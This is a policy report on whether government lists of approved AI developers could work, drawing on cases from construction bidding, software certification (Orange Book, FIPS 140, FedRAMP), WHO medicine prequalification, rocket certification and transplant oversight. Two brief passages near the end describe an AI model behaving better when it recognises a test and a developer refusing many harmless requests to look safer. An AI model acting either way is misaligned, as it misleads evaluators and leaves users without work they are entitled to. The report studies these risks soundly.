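Open bidding also did not guarantee that firms would bid. Iwamatsu and Endo examined 142,672 construction contracts in the Tokyo region between 2001 and 2022, when most public buyers were moving from designated to general bidding. The national construction ministry made most of the change between 2005 and 2007. Over the whole period, the number of bidders fell and single-bidder contests became more common. Such contests made up 14.5% of national contracts, and their winning prices were closer to the price ceiling.

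Opening the bidding was probably not the main cause. Single bids became common when builders were busy with private work, and again during the reconstruction after the 2011 earthquake. They became rarer after the 2008 financial crisis, when private work was scarce. In 2017 and 2018 the Tokyo government tried cancelling contests that attracted only one bidder, but it gave up because the cancellations disrupted its projects and the industry opposed them.

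### How far do these cases apply to AI?

Britain could make Hawker compete for orders of its own bomber, the Hart, because Vickers could build it too. A government can't normally ask one AI developer to supply another's model, because the developer that made it keeps it to itself. A rival can offer only its own model, so the agency would also have to bear the cost of switching. Open models are an exception, because several companies can run the same one and compete on price. A list that excluded open models would therefore remove the closest equivalent to the competition between Hawker and Vickers.

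Britain's reason for sharing out orders is also weaker for AI, because frontier developers can usually survive on sales to private customers, as de Havilland did. A government might still need to support firms that build systems with no private use, such as tools for secret military networks.

Separate product tests would be useful for AI too, but they would have to be much faster. Trenchard's ministry planned to keep aircraft in service for seven years, so it could accept a year of testing. A year is far too long for AI models. If a government can't test each new version, it will have to rely on its judgement of the developer, and will need assurance from its list that Britain never needed from its own.

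Japanese builders could take turns winning because public bodies offered a steady supply of separate contracts. AI developers sell continuing services and also compete for private customers, which makes it harder to take turns. But a few listed developers could still agree to oppose a tougher safety test, and each would save money if the others kept to the agreement. An official who could drop a company from the list without giving reasons might even help them by punishing any company that broke the agreement.

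Mie's reform still required firms to qualify but no longer let officials choose among those that did. A government could do the same for AI by letting every developer that meets published requirements sell to it. But the district rule suggests that other conditions could still keep developers out. If an AI list also required a domestic headquarters or several years of government work, Cedar could pass the safety test and still be unable to bid.

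## Did approved lists make government software more secure?

The US government has run three large schemes for examining computer products before agencies rely on them. The Orange Book covered operating systems from 1983, FIPS 140 covers encryption, and FedRAMP covers cloud services. They helped make some basic protections standard, but there is little evidence that approved products withstood attacks better than others. Approval was often slow. In one recent case, officials approved a Microsoft service largely because agencies already used it, even though their own reviewers did not trust it.

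### Grading operating systems

In the 1970s, the US armed forces paid contractors to build systems that would let people with different security clearances share the same computers without seeing each other's secrets. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) recounts how the Defense Department switched late in the decade to a plan in which computer companies would build their own commercial products and the government would test and grade them.

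The US Department of Defense set up a testing centre within the National Security Agency in 1981. Two years later it published the centre's criteria, which had seven grades and became known as the Orange Book.

| Grade | What a product needed |
|---|---|
| D | Nothing, since it had not reached a higher grade |
| C1 | Ways for users to protect their own files |
| C2 | Individual log-ins, records of what users did, and no leftover data in new files |
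| B1 | Security labels such as "Secret" on files, and rules that users could not override |
| B2 and B3 | An increasingly strict design, based on a written model of the security rules |
| A1 | Mathematical proof that the design followed the model |

The centre expected companies to start at C2 and work their way up. Its staff called B1 "training wheels".

The early results surprised some companies. A draft of the criteria had named IBM's RACF, a security add-on for mainframes, as a likely C2 product, but in 1984 it earned the lower C1 rating, apparently because a new file could contain data from a deleted one. IBM's engineers thought preventing this would slow the product down too much. A competing product did prevent it and earned a C2, so in this case the safer design got the higher rating.

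Other disputes had less to do with security. The people who wrote the criteria had worked together for years and knew what they meant by a phrase like "named objects", but other people did the evaluations. One entry on the forum that evaluators shared with companies defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". Evaluators also began to demand detailed design documents for C2 and B1 products, although the criteria required little. Companies hired people to write them, and Lipner reports that the documents served to satisfy the evaluators rather than guide the programmers.

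Approval at the top grades could take years. Blacker, a system for securing a military network, earned an A1 rating in 1991 after five years of evaluation. The centre completed only 20 evaluations across all grades between 1984 and 1990, including repeat evaluations of the same products.

### "C2 by '92"

Few companies were reaching the higher grades, so the government tried to create demand for systems with lower ones. A 1987 policy required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, under the slogan "C2 by '92".

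Companies responded late. The centre had completed 30 evaluations by the end of 1992, and it completed 28 of the scheme's 76 in 1994 and 1995. An agency that took the deadline literally would have had few products to choose from. Lipner still thinks the policy worked, because most big companies eventually submitted their standard operating systems and agencies could hardly buy one that had not gone through a C2 evaluation.

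Products with the higher grades sold poorly. Agencies asked for strong security in tenders, then waived or weakened the requirement. By the time a product had passed evaluation, it was expensive and looked dated beside ordinary products, so few agencies bought it, and the low sales kept the price high. The original version of Honeywell's SCOMP, the first product to earn an A1 grade, sold fewer than 30 copies. Digital Equipment cancelled its A1 project in 1990 for lack of customers. Lipner was the manager who made that decision, so he knows the commercial problem first-hand but also has an interest in defending the cancellation.

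The higher grades also required some controls that were hard to use. A message system built on the same security model proved almost unusable when the Naval Research Laboratory tried it. Commercial customers didn't want such controls, and Lipner concludes that the government was too small a market to change how companies built their products.

The scheme was also badly suited to the computers of the 1990s. Schaefer's *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* notes that the grades explicitly addressed standalone machines, whereas offices were by then connecting theirs to networks. Only US companies could apply, so other countries set up their own schemes and companies had to pass twice. In 1999 governments agreed on an international replacement, the Common Criteria.

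The Orange Book probably did some good at the lower grades. Log-ins, file permissions and records of user activity are now ordinary features, although Lipner leaves open whether companies would have added them anyway. But when specialists began looking for flaws in commercial products in the late 1990s, they found that evaluated products resisted attack no better than the rest. Lipner gives no figures for this, but in 2014 the officials who ran the successor scheme announced that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify the cost. Their conclusion is more believable because they had every reason to defend such evaluations.

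### Testing encryption

FIPS 140 is a narrower standard. It covers the cryptographic modules (hardware or software that encrypts data) that federal agencies use to protect sensitive information. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the validation programme jointly with a Canadian agency.

The maker of a module first hires an accredited laboratory to test it. According to NIST's *Modules In Process*, the laboratory then sends its results to the programme, whose reviewers return comments. The laboratory answers, sometimes after more tests, and the module receives a certificate once both sides have settled every point. The government therefore mostly checks someone else's testing. Celi, Calis and colleagues (2026) say the programme validates "third-party assertions".

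Small specialists such as wolfSSL and the Legion of the Bouncy Castle have modules in the queue alongside Apple, Google and Samsung. The wait has been a bigger problem than the range of applicants. Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue* put the government's part of the process at 728 days in May 2024 for modules under the current version of the standard, up from 647 days the previous October.

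In 2024, NIST tried to shorten the queue by issuing interim certificates after a less rigorous review, according to *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* (2024) by atsec, a testing laboratory. The certificates lasted two years instead of the usual five. Atsec thought the queue had become much shorter, but Lawlor (2025), from another laboratory, said the measure had not significantly reduced the waiting time. Lawlor estimated that about 15 people were reviewing 236 modules and counted seven validations in August and September 2025. At that rate, clearing the queue would have taken more than five years.

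Validation has since become faster. In early 2026 NIST's last 30 validations had taken 348 days on average, and the backlog had fallen to about six months from nearly two years in 2020, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). NIST's *Modules In Process List* for 30 November 2026 includes 181 modules, 172 of them by name. Only 13 of the named modules were waiting for a review to start, nine of them for about a month or less and the other four, all from the memory maker SK hynix, since 2025. Roughly 70 were under review, and about 50 were back with the laboratories, which had comments to answer.

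The wait for a reviewer has almost disappeared, but the whole process still takes months. SafeLogic submitted a module on 19 May 2026, and in *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*, Archer (2026) expected validation before the end of the year. At the end of November, the module was still in the comment stage.

A module can spend most of a long approval process waiting for its review to start. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for an Amazon module, compiled from saved copies of NIST's list, shows that the module had spent at least 377 days in the process by June 2026. It waited 329 of those days for a review that took 25. Billing can also cause delays, because some submissions cannot move forward until NIST has received its fee. Lawlor noted that during the government shutdown of October 2025, the reviewers counted as essential staff but the people who handled the fees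 did not.

None of these figures measure whether validated modules suffer fewer successful attacks. The programme has the more modest aim of giving buyers confidence that a module implements encryption as the standard requires.

### When the approved version is the old one

A certificate covers only the version the laboratory tested. Suppose the benefits agency's chatbot protects claimants' data with version 1 of a validated module, and a researcher finds a serious flaw in the module. The maker fixes the flaw within a week and releases version 2, which has no certificate yet. Until version 2 is certified, the agency can obey the rule only by keeping the flawed version or switching the chatbot off.

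If each new version took 348 days to validate and the maker had to repair something every four months, the approved version would usually be three repairs behind. A small repair may need less review than a new module, which would shorten the gap.

A change of standard can make the problem worse. According to Lawlor, every certificate under the previous version of FIPS 140 was due to expire on 22 September 2026, and even before that date makers could no longer submit revised modules under it. A company that repaired an older module in the last year of its certificate would presumably have had to qualify under the new standard, which required extra testing.

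At the six-week pace of the earlier example, an AI developer would be eight versions ahead of its approved model after 348 days. NIST hopes to cut the approval time for encryption to days. *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (Geddis, Gabiam and colleagues, 2026) proposes to do this with test evidence and submissions in standard formats that computers can process. Automation suits encryption because an encryption method has one correct output for each input, which a machine can check. Most of what a chatbot might tell a user can't be checked this way, because there is no single correct answer to compare it with.

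### FedRAMP and the search for a sponsor

The government set up FedRAMP after a 2011 policy required agencies to move to cloud services where they could. Until then, each agency had examined services for itself, and FedRAMP was supposed to let all agencies rely on a single examination of each service.

A cloud company hires an outside firm to assess how its service protects data. Traditionally it also needed a sponsor, an agency willing to review the service and vouch for it. FedRAMP's staff then checked the file. The sponsor did much of the work, and every other agency could use the result for free, so agencies had good reason to wait for another to volunteer. In 2024 the Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, said several agencies sponsored none of the services they used. FedRAMP (2025) quoted the complaint in an account of its own problems.

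The backlog had reached nearly 90 services, and the plan was to authorise 50 in the year. At that rate, the last company in line would have waited almost two years. A small firm like Cedar might not have got into the line at all, because few agencies would do months of work for a product they had never used.

FedRAMP also required companies to get permission for significant changes to a service they had already qualified. A few overworked agency security teams held up the reviews, so agencies across the government had to wait for new features.

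According to ProPublica, the Government Accountability Office found around 2020 that agencies' reviews were sometimes inadequate, and FedRAMP had authorised many services despite missing details. FedRAMP's staff began to examine new applications more closely at about the time a very large one arrived.

### How Microsoft's GCC High got its approval

GCC High is a version of Microsoft's office software for sensitive government data. The Justice Department reviewed it, accepted it and began using it in early 2020. FedRAMP received the file that April. ProPublica reconstructed what followed from internal memos, emails and meeting minutes, and from interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

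FedRAMP's reviewers asked Microsoft for diagrams showing where its service encrypted data as it moved between servers. Microsoft said this was too difficult for the whole suite, so the reviewers asked it to start with the email service, but they never got the detail they wanted even for that. They said Amazon and Google routinely supplied such diagrams. Microsoft's representative, John Bergin, replied that there was no standard for drawing them, so something was always missing.

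In October 2023, FedRAMP's interim director ended the review and told Microsoft it would have to start again. By then, his staff had spent only 480 hours on the application over three and a half years, the equivalent of 12 weeks of full-time work by one person.

Agencies could use the service in the meantime, and it spread from the Justice Department to other agencies and to defence contractors such as Boeing. When FedRAMP met Microsoft in December 2023, the Justice Department's chief information officer sided with the company. Giving up the service would have been costly for her department, and without FedRAMP's approval she would have been the official to blame if hackers broke in.

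A new FedRAMP director restarted the review in 2024 with a different team. The team managed to examine only two of the suite's many services, and found fundamental problems in how Microsoft looked for weaknesses and how quickly it fixed them. It reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture", but noted that refusing authorisation would affect several agencies that already used the product. FedRAMP authorised GCC High on 26 December 2024, with conditions and a cover report that warned agencies of unknown risks.

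Several of ProPublica's sources are anonymous, and former reviewers may want to defend their work. But the most important evidence is the team's own written summary. When reporters read the findings to Bergin, he called them "pretty damning". Microsoft says FedRAMP never gave it this feedback, that it supplied comprehensive documentation throughout, and that it has since met the conditions.

The outside assessment did not settle the matter either. A former reviewer told ProPublica that both assessment firms hired by Microsoft had admitted in private that they could not get all the information they needed. One of them, Kratos, denies this and stands by its recommendation. Because the companies under assessment pay the assessors, FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share in confidence any criticism they did not want to put in a report, which suggests that the official reports were not fully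 candid.

ProPublica does not report a break-in that exploited the gaps in the GCC High review. But in 2023 Chinese state hackers stole emails from senior officials through GCC, a cheaper version that FedRAMP had authorised. In 2025 the Justice Department learned from the press, not from FedRAMP, that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain GCC High, although the department did not allow foreigners to do such work. Microsoft's written security plan did not mention the engineers, though the company says it had told officials about them before 2020. Microsoft has since ended the practice.

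### The fast route for AI

In 2025, FedRAMP began to replace its old process with one called 20x, in which companies use automated checks to show that their security controls work. GSA (2025) said this would cut authorisation time "from months to a few weeks", and that August it gave AI services priority. AI companies would no longer need a sponsor to enter the process, according to GSA's *AI in action* (2025).

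OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise was the first service on the priority list. FedRAMP explained that a council of federal chief information officers had recommended it, that more than five large agencies wanted it and that GSA's schedule already offered it. Cedar could now apply without a sponsor but would need far more support from agencies to get the same priority.

The process was faster than before, though not as fast as GSA had suggested. OpenAI planned to obtain the lowest level of authorisation by early November 2025. At the end of December, GSA still expected to complete its first three authorisations for AI services in January. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that it had reached the next level, Moderate, eight months after the priority route opened. The autumn government shutdown may explain some of the delay.

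The second phase of 20x was open only to services that had passed the first phase, prioritised AI services and a few kinds of tools that FedRAMP considered critical. FedRAMP received 14 qualifying submissions, issued the first authorisations on 6 March and had approved six more companies by 27 April (FedRAMP, 2026).

Automation could ease the problem of outdated approvals. FedRAMP (2025) included "ongoing authorization" in the second phase, so a company can supply evidence as its service changes instead of waiting for a new examination. FedRAMP wants every authorised provider to supply machine-readable security data by early 2027, according to Federal News Network's *CIO council building list of ‘top-tier’ services amid FedRAMP reforms* (2025).

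But FedRAMP is approving services at a record pace with fewer people. It has about two dozen employees and a budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade. Former staff told ProPublica that it had become little more than a rubber stamp. GSA says it has strengthened oversight. It also says the programme's job is to give agencies the information to decide whether a service is secure enough, not to decide for them. Many agencies lack the staff to make that decision.

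### Slow tests, weak tests and dependence

Slow testing caused the waits for encryption certificates, the FedRAMP backlog and part of the Orange Book's failure at the higher grades, where products were out of date by the time they passed. More reviewers or better automation can fix such delays, as NIST's shorter queue suggests, although some of that improvement may have come from lighter reviews.

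The Orange Book's evaluators checked for particular features and studied design documents, but products that passed were still open to attack. Faster evaluations would still have given buyers false confidence. FedRAMP had a similar weakness because it relied on reports from firms that the applicants paid. An AI evaluation could fail in the same way if it checked whether a developer had written safety policies but not whether its models resisted misuse.

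The GCC High case is different because the reviewers raised the right doubts in the first year and repeated them in the last. By then, a refusal would have disrupted the agencies that used the service, and officials accepted a risk they could not measure to avoid that disruption. Other large suppliers could reasonably conclude that a widely used product will not fail review.

The slow review made this dependence worse, because the service spread while FedRAMP waited for diagrams. A firm decision at the end of 2020 would have affected far fewer users. The government could have barred agencies from using the service until FedRAMP approved it, but because the queue was up to two years long, such a rule would also have kept them from using good products.

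## What happened when a place on the list depended on measured results?

A government can tie a place on its list to results only if it can measure them. The World Health Organization (WHO) examines medicines before aid agencies buy them, and listed medicines have done much better than others in later laboratory tests. The US Air Force examined rockets before using them to launch military satellites. SpaceX passed that examination and ended a monopoly, though it also went to court. Launch prices fell. Medicare, the US public health insurer for older and disabled people, judged transplant hospitals by how many of their patients survived. In 2019 it dropped that condition for hospitals renewing their approval, out of concern that they were turning away risky patients and organs.

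### Medicines for aid agencies

As of 2018, only 50 of WHO's 194 member states could enforce adequate quality controls on medicines, according to *A survey of nongovernmental organizations on their use of WHO’s prequalification programme*. WHO therefore examines products itself, in a process called prequalification. WHO began with vaccines and added medicines in 2001. According to *Speeding Access to Vaccines and Medicines in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*, Gavi, which funds vaccines for poorer countries, typically requires such an assessment before it pays for a product, as do the UN children's agency UNICEF and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria.

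A manufacturer submits a dossier of evidence about its product. WHO reviews the dossier, sends the product to a laboratory for testing, and inspects the factory. It also inspects any outside research company that ran studies for the manufacturer. If the factory passes, WHO publishes a summary of the inspection, and removes it if a later inspection finds that the factory no longer meets the standard.

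*Relationship between Prices and Quality of Essential Medicines from Different Manufacturers* stresses that WHO approval covers one product made at one site. Suppose a company makes the same malaria tablets in two cities, and inspectors find that workers at one factory skip a purity test. WHO can act against that factory while aid agencies keep buying from the other. A list of approved AI developers would not allow such a narrow removal.

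The best evidence for the scheme comes from laboratory tests of medicines already on the market. *Combating poor-quality anti-malarial medicines* cites a 2008 survey in which 3 of 83 prequalified medicines (4%) failed to meet standards, compared with 29 of 48 others (60%). In a later comparison of drugs containing artemisinin, the main ingredient of modern malaria treatment, the odds of poor quality were a tenth as high for prequalified products as for others.

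A smaller study in Malawi, *Low Prevalence of Substandard and Falsified Antimalarial and Antibiotic Medicines*, tested 28 samples of prequalified medicines from four manufacturers, and none failed. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because there were so few samples. If 10% of such medicines were bad, all 28 samples would still pass about one time in 20.

These comparisons can't show that prequalification made manufacturers more careful, because careful manufacturers may have been more likely to apply. A government that hopes a list will change how AI developers behave needs to know which explanation is right, although an aid agency that only wants to avoid bad tablets does not.

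### A list that let newcomers in

WHO's list of prequalified medicines probably helped new suppliers more than it hurt them. WHO created it to find affordable generic HIV drugs of good quality, most of which Indian companies made. Many agencies did not trust Indian regulators' oversight, according to *Should Digital Interventions for HIV Self-Testing Be Regulated*. Prequalification let unfamiliar manufacturers prove their quality to buyers who would otherwise have preferred a well-known brand. Having more eligible manufacturers should also lower prices, although each must recover the cost of meeting the standard.

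A listed manufacturer gains access to international tenders, easier registration of its product in some countries, and more trust from other buyers. Supporters of AI lists hope that private customers will likewise trust listed developers more.

Most generic makers still sell without WHO's approval. Researchers who collected medicines in Cameroon, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Nigeria found 158 generic makers from outside the countries with the strictest regulators, and only 12 had a published WHO inspection report. The list protects patients who get their medicine through an aid agency much more than those who buy tablets in a shop.

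The scheme has also had trouble keeping up with its growth. It now lists more than 1,700 products, including diagnostic tests and products that control disease-carrying insects. Blaschke, Lumpkin and Hartman (2019) warned in *The World Health Organization Prequalification Program and Clinical Pharmacology in 2030* that the rising number of products was straining its resources. Aid agencies can reduce the strain by accepting approval from a strict national regulator in place of WHO's, so that products don't have to wait for a second review.

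### How the US launch market closed

The US Air Force began a new rocket programme in 1995 and planned to pick one company. In 1997 the Defense Department decided to keep two, Boeing and Lockheed Martin, because forecasters expected enough private customers to support both. The customers didn't appear. In 2003 the department's estimate of the programme's cost rose by 77% in a year, according to the Government Accountability Office's briefing *Launch Services New Entrant Certification Guide* (2013).

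In 2006 the two companies combined their launch businesses into United Launch Alliance (ULA), which promised savings of $100 million to $150 million a year. ULA cut its own costs, but the programme as a whole kept getting more expensive. SpaceX's *Complaint* (2014), which opened its lawsuit, put the price of a basic rocket at $264 million in 2007 and about $404 million in 2015. SpaceX calculated these figures from budget requests and had an obvious interest in making the prices look bad, but GAO also cited large price increases as a reason to bring back competition.

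In 2011 the Air Force published a guide explaining how a new company could get its rocket certified. Until then it had no certification process for new companies, and ULA was its only certified supplier.

### What a new rocket company had to show

The Air Force wanted a rocket whose design would succeed at least 98% of the time. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Air Force’s Certification of Space Launch Vehicles* (2020) describes four ways a company could support a claim that its rocket met that standard. They ranged from 14 successful flights of the same rocket in a row, with a lighter review, to two in a row, with a very deep examination of the company's designs, tests and manufacturing.

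Flights alone can't prove 98% reliability. A rocket that fails one time in ten has an 81% chance of surviving two flights in a row and a 23% chance of surviving 14. To be 95% sure that a rocket is at least 98% reliable, the Air Force would have to watch 149 flights without a failure. It had to get the rest of its confidence from engineers who studied the rocket.

A company also had to meet conditions that had less to do with reliability. Its rocket had to lift at least 20,000 pounds into low orbit and fly from bases in both Florida and California. The company had to load satellites with the rocket standing upright, even if it had designed the rocket to be loaded on its side. The Air Force said it would keep this rule even if changing it would save a lot of money, because existing satellites had to be loaded upright.

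GAO interviewed all four companies seeking certification. They were generally satisfied with the process but complained about several advantages ULA had. The Defense Department paid ULA about $1 billion a year to support launch facilities and other infrastructure. The newcomers had few chances to build a flight record, because the Air Force classed nearly all its satellites as too important to risk on an unproven rocket. To help, the Air Force offered two research missions, and it also counted commercial flights if the rocket was identical.

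The most serious complaint was about a technical document on how satellites and rockets fit together. ULA helped the Air Force revise it in 2012, and some of the changes matched what ULA's rockets could already do. The Air Force didn't invite the newcomers to comment. Officials told GAO the changes would have little effect on the newcomers, but admitted they hadn't checked. Critics of AI lists expect incumbents to shape the criteria in this way, although the Air Force said the changes reflected what its satellites needed.

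### SpaceX goes to court

In late 2012 the Defense Department planned to buy up to 36 rocket cores from United Launch Alliance (ULA) without competition and to take bids for as many as 14 other launches. ULA got its order in December 2013, less than 20 days before SpaceX made its last certification flight. Three months later the Air Force postponed about half of the competitive launches, and SpaceX sued.

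SpaceX wanted the court to stop further purchases from ULA that SpaceX could have competed for. The Air Force replied that SpaceX had known about the plan and missed its chance to bid, according to Defense Daily's *Air Force Requests Dismissal Of SpaceX Lawsuit, Says Company Missed Opportunity*. In July 2014 the judge refused to dismiss the case (Knauth 2014, *Judge Puts SpaceX's Launch Protest On Path To Arbitration*).

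SpaceX and the Air Force settled in January 2015. SpaceX dropped the lawsuit and ULA kept its contract, but the Air Force agreed to open more launches to competition and to finish the certification efficiently. Elon Musk, SpaceX's founder, had accused officials of slowing the certification in the hope of later getting jobs with ULA's parent companies. The Air Force said it still had engineering analysis to do, according to SpaceNews (2015).

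The Air Force certified SpaceX's Falcon 9 in May 2015, after a review that took two years, more than $60 million and 150 people. Reviewers checked 125 criteria, watched three flights and carried out 700 audits, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *SpaceX Certified for National Security Launches*. Inside Defense reported that an independent panel found the process lacked a clear purpose and may have been broader than a first certification required.

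Few small companies could survive such a review without other income. SpaceX could, because it was already launching for NASA and private customers.

### Prices and failures after 2015

SpaceX won the first competitive contract in April 2016 for $82.7 million. An Air Force general said this was about 40% below the government's estimate for earlier missions, according to Fortune (2016). That implies an earlier cost of about $138 million and a saving of $55 million on one launch, nearly as much as the Air Force had spent on certification.

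SpaceX had effectively no competition for this contract because ULA had decided not to bid (Inside GNSS, *SpaceX Snares GPS III Launch Services Contract*, 2016). But ULA was already responding to its new rival with plans to bring the price of its main rocket below $100 million, drop a more expensive one and cut 875 jobs, about a quarter of its workforce.

In its next contract, SpaceX charged $96.5 million for a similar launch, 17% more than before. Main Engine Cut Off's *SpaceX Wins GPS III Launch, More Info on Phase 1A* (2017) quotes a suspected reason: SpaceX understood the Air Force's strict requirements better by then. The blog's own explanation was that SpaceX only had to undercut its rivals. If both explanations are right, the first price overstated the lasting saving, and two companies were too few to push prices down to cost.

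ULA's rockets had been expensive but reliable. By 2015 the company had completed 98 successful launches in a row, according to Breaking Defense. Rockets that were exactly 98% reliable would have only a 14% chance of matching that record, so ULA's were probably better than the standard. SpaceX's rockets were less proven. In June 2015, a month after the Air Force certified the Falcon 9, one broke up while carrying cargo to the International Space Station for NASA. One failure doesn't show that the certification was wrong, since a rocket that is 98% reliable will still fail on one flight in 50 on average.

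The Air Force also used the process for ULA's next rocket, Vulcan. ULA applied in February 2015, but Vulcan wasn't certified until March 2025, partly because of a booster problem on its second flight. After certification, another problem threatened to ground Vulcan for several months, although the satellites on board reached the right orbit. Erwin reported in *Space Force weighs launch alternatives as Vulcan faces potential months-long grounding* that the Space Force, which had taken over military launches, moved one satellite to SpaceX. It could do this because it had a second certified supplier. If ULA had been the only company on the list, as in 2014, the satellite would have had to wait.

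### New firms every year

The Space Force now divides its launches into two "lanes". Lane 2 is for the demanding missions. Lane 1 is for newer companies that can meet only some of the requirements, according to GAO. A company can therefore start with easier launches without first qualifying to carry the most valuable satellites.

The Space Force plans to admit new companies to Lane 1 every year. In July 2026 it added two start-ups, Impulse Space and Relativity Federal, for a total of seven eligible companies. It gave each start-up a $5 million order for an assessment of its risks and abilities, according to Defense Daily's *Space Force NSSL Phase 3, Lane 1 Field Now At Seven*. A list of approved AI developers could also admit new companies every year and pay them for an assessment. The payment would help a small firm like Cedar.

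SpaceX still gets much of the work. In January 2026 the Space Force awarded nine Lane 1 launches worth $739 million, all to SpaceX, according to MeriTalk's *Space Force Awards Task Orders for Missile Capabilities*. The newcomers may not be ready yet, or SpaceX may be the best choice. The newcomers could still win a share later, because the Space Force has since tripled the Lane 1 spending cap to $17 billion, according to SatNews' *US Space Force Triples NSSL Phase 3 Lane 1 Capacity to $17B* (2026).

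### Judging transplant hospitals by survival

From 2007, a hospital's transplant programme could lose its eligibility for Medicare funding if its patients died or lost their new organs too often.

Judging hospitals by simple survival rates would have penalized those that took the sickest patients, so Medicare compared each hospital's observed results with its expected ones. The expected number of deaths or failed organs is what an average hospital would have had with the same kinds of patients and donors. Suppose one hospital performs 100 transplants on fairly healthy people and five fail, when the expected number was three. Another performs 100 on very ill people and nine fail, when the expected number was ten. The second hospital has the better record, despite having more failures, because it had fewer than expected.

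Doctors may still have reason to avoid a risky patient, because the formula can't include everything they know. Suppose the formula puts a kidney's chance of failing at 8%, but the surgeon sees a problem that makes the real chance 15%. Accepting the kidney would, on average, add 0.15 to the hospital's observed failures but only 0.08 to its expected ones. Refusing it wouldn't hurt the hospital's score, even if the patient later died waiting for another.

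Chance also affects results, especially at small hospitals. In the United States, about 5% of kidneys from dead donors fail within a year, according to *Disparities in Acceptance of Deceased Donor Kidneys*. An average hospital that transplants 50 of these a year should expect two or three failures, but it has about a 10% chance of at least five, twice the expected number. A hospital whose real failure rate is twice the average would reach five only 57% of the time. With 500 transplants, an average hospital would almost never have twice the expected number.

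### Did hospitals turn away patients and organs?

American hospitals discarded many usable kidneys. Between 2000 and 2015, they threw away about 17% of the kidneys that surgeons had recovered from donors. *Risk Aversion, Organ Utilization and Changing Behavior* describes a way to check whether these kidneys were usable. A donor usually gives two kidneys, and sometimes one hospital discarded the first while a different hospital transplanted the second. In some groups of such pairs, more than 90% of the transplanted kidneys were still working after a year.

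French hospitals discarded about 9% of kidneys, roughly half the American rate. Researchers estimated that French hospitals would have accepted 62% of the kidneys American hospitals discarded, or about 17,400. Transplanting them would have given patients about 132,000 extra years with a working kidney in the ten years after surgery, or seven to eight years per kidney.

It is much less certain that Medicare's rule caused the waste. One analysis found that a wider range of donors, including older and sicker ones, could explain more than 80% of the discard rate between 1987 and 2015. Much of that period came before the rule, and France differs from the United States in many other ways.

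Some transplant researchers blame the performance reviews. *Increasing Access to Kidney Transplantation for Black and Asian Patients* argues that the threat of sanctions from Medicare and the national transplant network makes hospitals choose the patients most likely to do well. *Association Between Declined Offers of Deceased Donor Kidney Allograft and Outcomes* found that hospitals were becoming more selective about organs and suggests, more cautiously, that the official focus on short-term survival may be part of the reason. But it didn't compare hospitals that faced the rule with similar ones that didn't, so it can't separate the rule's effect from other causes.

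When Medicare dropped the survival condition for renewals in 2019, it acted on a plausible but unproven worry. The transplant network kept reviewing hospitals. Until December 2021, when it approved broader measures, it looked only at whether patients and their new organs survived the first year, which ignored people a hospital had never operated on.

### Which scheme is the best guide to AI?

An outcome is most useful for deciding who stays on a list if it occurs often enough to measure and a supplier can't easily fake it. The three schemes differ greatly on both points.

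| | Medicines | Rockets | Transplants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | A tablet meets the standard | A satellite reaches orbit | The patient and the organ survive a year |
| How often examiners can observe it | Whenever they test a sample | Only a few times for a new rocket | Dozens of times a year at many hospitals |
| Easiest way to look better than you are | Make good tablets for the inspectors and bad ones later | Very hard, because everyone notices a failed launch | Refuse risky patients and organs |

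Medicines are the easiest case to test. Inspectors can buy tablets in a shop without telling the manufacturer and test as many as they can afford. AI examiners can also test a model thousands of times, including through an ordinary customer's account. Unlike a tablet, though, a model might behave better during a test if it has learned to recognise one.

The transplant scheme suggests a risk in judging developers by their reported incidents. A developer could improve its numbers by preventing harm, but also by no longer looking for harm or by writing fewer reports. It could also refuse many harmless requests, much as a hospital might refuse patients who would probably have survived. An examiner who counted only serious incidents would miss how those refusals hurt ordinary users.

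Serious harm from AI is rare, like a launch failure, but easier to hide. Suppose a careful developer has a 10% chance of a serious incident each year and a careless one has a 20% chance. The chance of a clean record after three years is 73% for the careful developer and 51% for the careless one. A clean record therefore barely helps the government tell them apart, even if it learns of every incident.

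The Air Force also had few outcomes to judge by, so it examined the rocket and its maker more closely. This is the most useful precedent for AI, but it depends on a product that changes slowly. If a company made a change that substantially affected a certified rocket's performance, the rocket had to restart the process from the beginning. That rule would be unworkable for AI models, which change every few weeks, if each review took as long as the Falcon 9's.

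## Can an AI developer's safety be measured well enough to decide who may sell?

Existing measures can probably identify a developer with very poor safety practices, but they can't reliably rank the leading developers. A government could use developers' reports about themselves, tests of their models, audits of the companies, and records of incidents, but a developer can make itself look safer than it is on all four. A seemingly reasonable rule against break-ins would have excluded at least three of the biggest American developers, based on what companies disclosed in 2026.

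### What developers report about themselves

A developer's own report costs the government almost nothing and can cover things outsiders never see, such as tests on unreleased models. But the developer decides which tests to run and which results to leave out, and an agency usually can't repeat the tests.

Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, studied what companies write when public buyers ask them for such a report. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 American public bodies, has a form called the AI FactSheet with 23 open questions on topics such as a product's purpose, training data and test results. Companies generally have to fill it in to join the coalition or sell to its members. This makes the form a mild eligibility rule, although the coalition mainly checks the answers for completeness, not accuracy.

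Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed nine people from companies and ten from public bodies. Two researchers also scored 39 completed forms on a scale from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive information). Companies did best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 forms earning the top score. But 21 forms gave no performance results, and most of those mentioned a measure such as accuracy without giving a number. None of the companies that reported results had used a publicly available dataset, so an agency couldn't compare one product with another. One company answered the question about performance by stating how much time its product saved on writing reports.

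The interviews help explain the gaps. Some companies treated the form as advertising, because the coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable registry. Others feared that competitors would learn their methods through public records requests. Firms that build on another company's model, as Dogwood builds its chatbot on Birch's in the earlier example, often couldn't describe the training data because the model's developer had never told them. A blank answer could therefore mean that a company was careless, cautious or uninformed. Kuehnert and colleagues advised the coalition not to certify products based on these forms alone.

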